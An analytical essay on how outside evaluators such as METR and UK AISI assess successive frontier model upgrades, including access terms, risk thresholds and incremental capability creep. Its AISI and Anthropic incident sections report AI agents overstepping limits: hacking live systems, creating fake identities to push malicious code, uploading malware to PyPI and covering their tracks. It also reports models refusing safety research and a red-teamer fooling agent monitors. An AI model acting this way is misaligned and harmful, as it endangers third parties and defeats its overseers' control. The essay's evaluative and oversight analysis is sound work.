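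In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, but METR's tasks were too easy to measure the model precisely. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

The obvious remedy is longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, called for tasks that take people from 16 hours to five days, and asked why METR had added so few. The labor required is probably part of the reason. If METR wanted 40 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. And if time horizons double every four months, then a little over five months after a model reached a 16-hour time horizon, a newer model could solve half of those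 tasks.

The post also objected that METR did not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses many customers use. If those harnesses make a model more effective, METR's results would understate what customers can do with it.

METR's questions have also changed. No test of Opus 5.5 can show whether AI had already sped up the research that produced it, because that depends on how Anthropic's staff worked, and only the company has those records. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

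Anthropic's information gives METR a broader view than it could get from 10 days of testing, but it also makes agreement between the two less informative. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic concluded that the model's effect on internal research was in line with current trends, and cited METR's findings as "consistent with this assessment." METR based those findings primarily on what Anthropic told it, so they aren't a second measurement of the effect, though they do show that knowledgeable outsiders drew a similar conclusion from the evidence they saw.

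The evidence can also be old by the time customers see it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, METR's observations were almost seven weeks old. Four days before the launch, METR had published a study based on much more internal information, and it referred readers of its summary to that study. AISI found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and the finished model.

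### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

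They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Upgrades undermine this kind of agreement. The argument that a model is low-risk because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each more capable version, even if the safeguards stay the same. An argument based on safeguards can survive an upgrade if they also work on the new model. METR's verdict on the July models therefore offers limited reassurance about Mythos 5.2.

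The review came out on October 20, 97 days after the date the August report covers. Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in that time. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Deeper access can produce a different kind of evidence. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that monitors with access to this material would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This conclusion depends on models continuing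 to write down their plans where a monitor can read them, so an upgrade that gives a model more control over its written reasoning would weaken the conclusion.

Outside reviews can also change what a developer writes. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public text. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to its partners.

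### Who controls what evaluators can publish?

Evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, which comes with conditions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR's agreements with Anthropic for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were unpaid, and each let Anthropic edit METR's draft summary.

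An unpaid evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model. Readers also can't see what the developer changed in the draft. METR was more specific about its October review of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

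Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators on October 15. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

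Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that under these terms Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A developer's right to redact can greatly limit the evidence an outside evaluator publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know how much they can't check, which they couldn't have learned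 from an edited summary alone.

Critics doubt that better access makes METR an effective check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

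METR's published work is some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in the February report and found the August report inadequate. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

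Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. The October terms give METR more freedom to object publicly to a launch, but no power to stop one.

### What AISI found after the launch

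AISI can run tests that most outsiders can't, because developers let it switch off the classifiers that block cyberattacks. It also tests alignment, sometimes before a model's release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent" and harder than tests of ability, because they have to establish what a model will do given the opportunity.

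UK AISI found much clearer misbehavior by accident. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that the models could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

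| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

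AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring for the test itself. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

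In the table, Mythos 5 appears more prone to this behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, inviting other agents to reuse its accounts, which later agents found and used. Much of the activity also came from one agent. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how likely Mythos 5 would be to behave this way in a fresh run.

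The test itself also encouraged some of the behavior. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or leave real people alone. But some agents went beyond the limits of the challenge even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real.

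### Why didn't anyone see it before the launch?

Rare behavior is hard to find in a short evaluation, but this behavior doesn't seem to have been rare under the right conditions. Even if it occurred in only 10% of runs, 20 independent runs of the same challenge would have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. Standard cyber benchmarks would not have revealed it, because they score whether an attack works, not whether the model stays within its instructions. METR's June tests of Mythos 5 assessed its ability to do research.

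Anthropic apparently already had a similar case in its own records. During a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before releases, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incident was one of three that Anthropic found in a search of its test records and disclosed on July 30.

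Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided it had relied too much on those statements. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

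Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. In a simulated hacking challenge with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This looks like a real improvement, but Anthropic is cautious because the newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

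These incidents are weak evidence about the product the public can buy. AISI had turned off the safeguards, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But safeguards can also fail. Some newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led them to treat the incident as harmless.

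Outside scrutiny helped even before it produced any findings. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also planned to have METR review an incident of its own. Gyges' concern about METR's staffing may be the most pressing of the three, because so much of this work now falls to one nonprofit.

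## Can several small upgrades cross a risk threshold unnoticed?

Several small upgrades can cross a risk threshold unnoticed if the developer compares each release only with the one before it. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model and found it safe. The model scores 40 on a test of a skill that becomes dangerous at 50, but the developer doesn't know the threshold. The test can't detect gains of less than 4 points, and each of the next five releases gains 3. The fourth release scores 52, but none of the comparisons detects a gain.

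| Release | True score | Gain over previous release | Gain over old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | – | – |
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

For each release, the developer detects no change and concludes that its old assessment still holds. The fourth release crosses the risk threshold, and by the fifth the gains total 15 points.

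In real tests, chance affects every measurement. If the measured gap between two versions has a standard error of 2 points, a true gain of 3 points will be measured as 4 or more about 31% of the time. If the developer runs new tests for every comparison, it has an 84% chance of at least one alarm over the five releases. But the alarm would be for a single upgrade with a measured gain of 4 or 5 points. The developer could investigate that upgrade, find no dramatic change and continue with its releases.

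Anthropic has measured two small gains in a row. On its internal capability index, Opus 5 scored 1.3 points above Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 scored another 1.3 points above Opus 5. Both gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

### Rules that would catch the total

The simplest fix is to compare every release with the same earlier model. In the example, the second release is 6 points above that model, a gain the test would detect 84% of the time. The third is 9 points above it, which the test would almost always detect. Anthropic's old policy worked roughly this way, while its current one lets the baseline rise with each system card.

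To compare upgrades against a fixed baseline, a developer must keep the old model and retest it whenever the test changes. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Opus 5's score fell by 4 points although the model hadn't changed. Comparing a new model's score with Opus 5's original score would have hidden a 4-point gain.

A developer can also set alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical, as Google DeepMind does. Its thresholds are meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

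The distance between the two levels has to cover the gain a developer expects before its next test, plus the error in a single score. In the example, each is about 3 points, so the alert level should be 44, and the second release would trigger an alert. A developer that tested only every other release would need an alert level of 41. Either way, the developer has to make a good guess about where the danger begins.

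A stricter rule would make the developer show that a gain is smaller than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the measured gain is 3, with a standard error of 2. The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 6.9, so the developer can't rule out a gain of more than 5 and has to do a full assessment. To get the upper end below 5, it would need to halve the standard error, which takes about four times as many tasks. An imprecise test normally makes it easier to report that nothing has changed, but would make it harder under this rule.

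Developers should also measure the margin from a fixed model. Otherwise, five releases could each pass with a gain of 3 over the previous one, for a total gain of 15. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, the drugs can get slightly worse every time, which researchers call biocreep.

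The EU's Code of Practice comes close to such a rule. It allows a lighter procedure for models that score no more than negligibly higher than an assessed one, but a developer could interpret "negligibly" as 1 point or 5.

### Saturated tests and thresholds without numbers

All these rules fail when a test is saturated. If the old model already scores 97%, no successor can gain more than 3 points, however much it has improved. Comparisons with the old model will show almost no change, and every new version will stay within a 5-point margin. But every new model will trigger an alert level, and the developer will have to decide whether to take the alert seriously.

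Anthropic had to make that decision when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. A helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those are good reasons to doubt the result, but they also mean that no score on this test could have been a clear warning.

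Anthropic also plans to retire a biology test that has two stated levels of concern. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' checks and assemble into dangerous viruses. A model reaches the lower level if it meets all five grading criteria for all 10 viruses with at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 did so for only one virus. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. That is a sensible reason to drop the test, but evaluators will lose a fixed scale for comparing later models with earlier ones.

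Many thresholds aren't numerical. Anthropic's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. A developer can't calculate how far a model is below such a threshold, so it can't set an alert level a fixed distance below it.

Results for Mythos 5.2 show the difficulty. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan research on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know how high a number would have changed that conclusion.

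He calls Anthropic's marginal judgments "a function of vibes." In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up moderately, and decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good. But he expects some future model to overcome the weaknesses that have kept earlier ones below the threshold, and he isn't convinced Anthropic would catch the change in advance with this method.

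Anthropic defends its reliance on judgment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), arguing that AI is developing too quickly for anyone to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that they may disagree about which arguments are strong. Most tests soon become outdated, which supports Anthropic's position. But a developer could update its tests regularly and still state, before each round of testing, which results would change its conclusion.

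### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds does include a number. It concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. Under the policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
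- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

The policy sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. First, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It has to compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

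Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain. If computing power only triples, as usual, training methods have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three years' worth of normal improvement in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

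√(labor × computing power)

A company would need nine times as much labor to triple the rate with the same computing power. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. That figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models.

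If Cotra is roughly right, employees would notice a large speedup in their own work well before the company's progress doubled. Their reports could serve as an early warning. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, but it has not set any.

Staff reports are weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticized the company's employee survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." In *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong, wunan quoted a comment about an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median twofold speedup. wunan didn't believe the figure, because people in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them.

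In its review, METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and this was the possibility that mattered by November.

The definition of the threshold has changed too. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed baseline, the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so double the rate was roughly 1,000-fold. The current baseline depends partly on Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which gives the company more room for judgment than a fixed baseline did. In April 2026, Anthropic also replaced its definition of doubling, which readers had found unclear, with a clearer one.

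### How the answer changed in five months

The table shows the threshold from June to November. The wording from Anthropic's share-offering documents comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares three versions of the filing.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgment or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Mythos 5 card | Not met |
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
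| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 card | Not met, for the same reasons as Mythos 5 |
| November 2 | Amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's study | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 card | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | Met, because of expected progress |

Anthropic explained its decisions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 by saying that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that the models were not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. By September it had stopped running its automated tests of research skills, so it relied on its capability index, evidence from internal use and judgment.

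Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5.1's effect on research was "in line with current trends," but if the trend is getting steeper, a model can match it and still bring the company closer to a doubling.

The reason Anthropic gave in September was also narrower than the policy, which covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. The card's wording may have been shorthand, but the difference mattered two months later.

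Anthropic had already nearly reached a different answer in its August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version learned only that the figure was below 2, not how close it was.

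In its review of the August report, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

### What METR's study found

METR's November study drew on much more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

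METR compared how quickly scores on Anthropic's capability index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

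METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this guess because of Anthropic's redactions. METR reports that even the people who saw the redacted evidence were unsure what to conclude, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the rate of progress has doubled, because it includes values both below and above 2. Anthropic would therefore act if it had to rule out a doubling, but not if it had to prove one first.

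The estimates also rose in small steps. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists figures of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model (Anthropic's smallest line) and 1.9 in METR's study, all below 2. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

METR's figure was the highest partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that with public models alone, the data could show a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, which is what Anthropic concluded in September. The unreleased models make that conclusion hard to defend, and a comparison between public releases would miss them.

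### "Not met" on Monday, "met" on Tuesday

On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed a doubling in current models. The new filing also dropped the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

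Zinner argues that both documents can be right, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. That is a fair reading, and it shows why system cards are a poor place to judge this threshold. The rate of progress depends on a series of models, and it can double because modest upgrades arrive more often, even if no single upgrade is unusually large.

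Mowshowitz objected to the decision in the card, which came days after METR published its estimate. Cotra also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. They have the stronger case under the policy's wording, because the threshold requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling, and the next day Anthropic announced that it expected one.

Anthropic's caution about what it had observed is easier to defend. METR's interval extends well below 2, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come mainly from factors other than AI. It also believed that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

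Acting on expectations has a clear advantage because evidence of faster progress can arrive late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators." By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, researchers have already finished the work that produced it. In its October filing, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

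The disadvantage is that outsiders can't examine the forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

Anthropic noticed the increase and was tracking it with METR's help, but the public learned of it late. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, which METR considers plausible, the announcement came almost four months later. Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

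Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop development when it reaches the threshold. Instead, the company plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It has promised to delay development only if it has, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

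The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed the AI-research threshold. The November announcement did not name any such model, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet.

### How risk can rise when ability doesn't

A model's ability is only one part of the risk of misuse. The expected harm is roughly

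attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success × damage

An upgrade that leaves the chance of success unchanged can still raise the total through price, speed, access or safeguards.

A lower price lets an attacker make more attempts. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same budget buys 25% more text. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker can afford 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. It rises to 72% with 125 attempts, and to 87% if the cost of an attempt halves. Extra attempts matter most for tasks such as writing exploits, where a program can check each attempt and the attacker can ignore the failures.

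A faster model can leave defenders less time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. An attack that takes 30 hours could take as few as 12, if most of that time is spent generating text. Faster agents can also do more before anyone stops them, and UK AISI took up to an hour to halt its runaway hacking test in July.

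Wider access increases the number of people who can misuse a model or lose control of an account. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programs through which organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Suppose each organization has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5% with 50 organizations and 63% with 1,000. Testing the model's weights would not reveal this added risk, which may well be worthwhile because defenders also benefit from wider access.

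A model can also become riskier as its developer relies on it more. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends partly on whether a company relies heavily on its AI systems and gives them extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore cross the threshold months after launch, without any upgrade, if employees give it more permissions.

A change to safeguards that looks small can have a large effect. If a classifier that used to catch 99% of dangerous requests now catches 98%, twice as many get through. This raises expected harm as much as doubling the model's chance of succeeding at those requests would.

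### How better safeguards can offset a gain

By the same calculation, risk can fall even when a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, 5% of them get past the safeguards and 2% of those succeed. The expected number of successes is 1. A new version triples the success rate to 6%, but better classifiers let only 1% of the attempts through, so the expected number falls to 0.6.

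Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it released Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it acknowledged that people could use the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. To release the model safely and quickly, Anthropic made the safeguards cautious, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. With Fable 5.1, it again chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

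Safeguards can also make up for imprecise tests. Anthropic isn't certain that its recent models have passed CB-1, its first threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it treats them as if they have and applies the corresponding protections. A gain of 3 points then matters less, because the protections don't depend on detecting it. Anthropic says that when suitable protections are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed the threshold. This could leave readers with little idea how far past the threshold later models are.

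The offset lasts only as long as the safeguards work. If someone published a jailbreak that let half of the 1,000 attempts through, the old model would produce 10 successes and the new one 30. Classifiers on the public product don't protect the model if someone steals the weights. They also can't slow down AI research inside the company, so Anthropic could not have used them to stay below its AI-research threshold.

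Developers can also loosen safeguards after a launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters in August. Most of the requests Anthropic stopped blocking were probably harmless, and the model became more useful to researchers. But the strict filters had been part of the case for releasing Fable 5 in June. After loosening a safeguard, a developer needs to check that the remaining ones still offset the risks from the model's abilities, even if the model hasn't changed.
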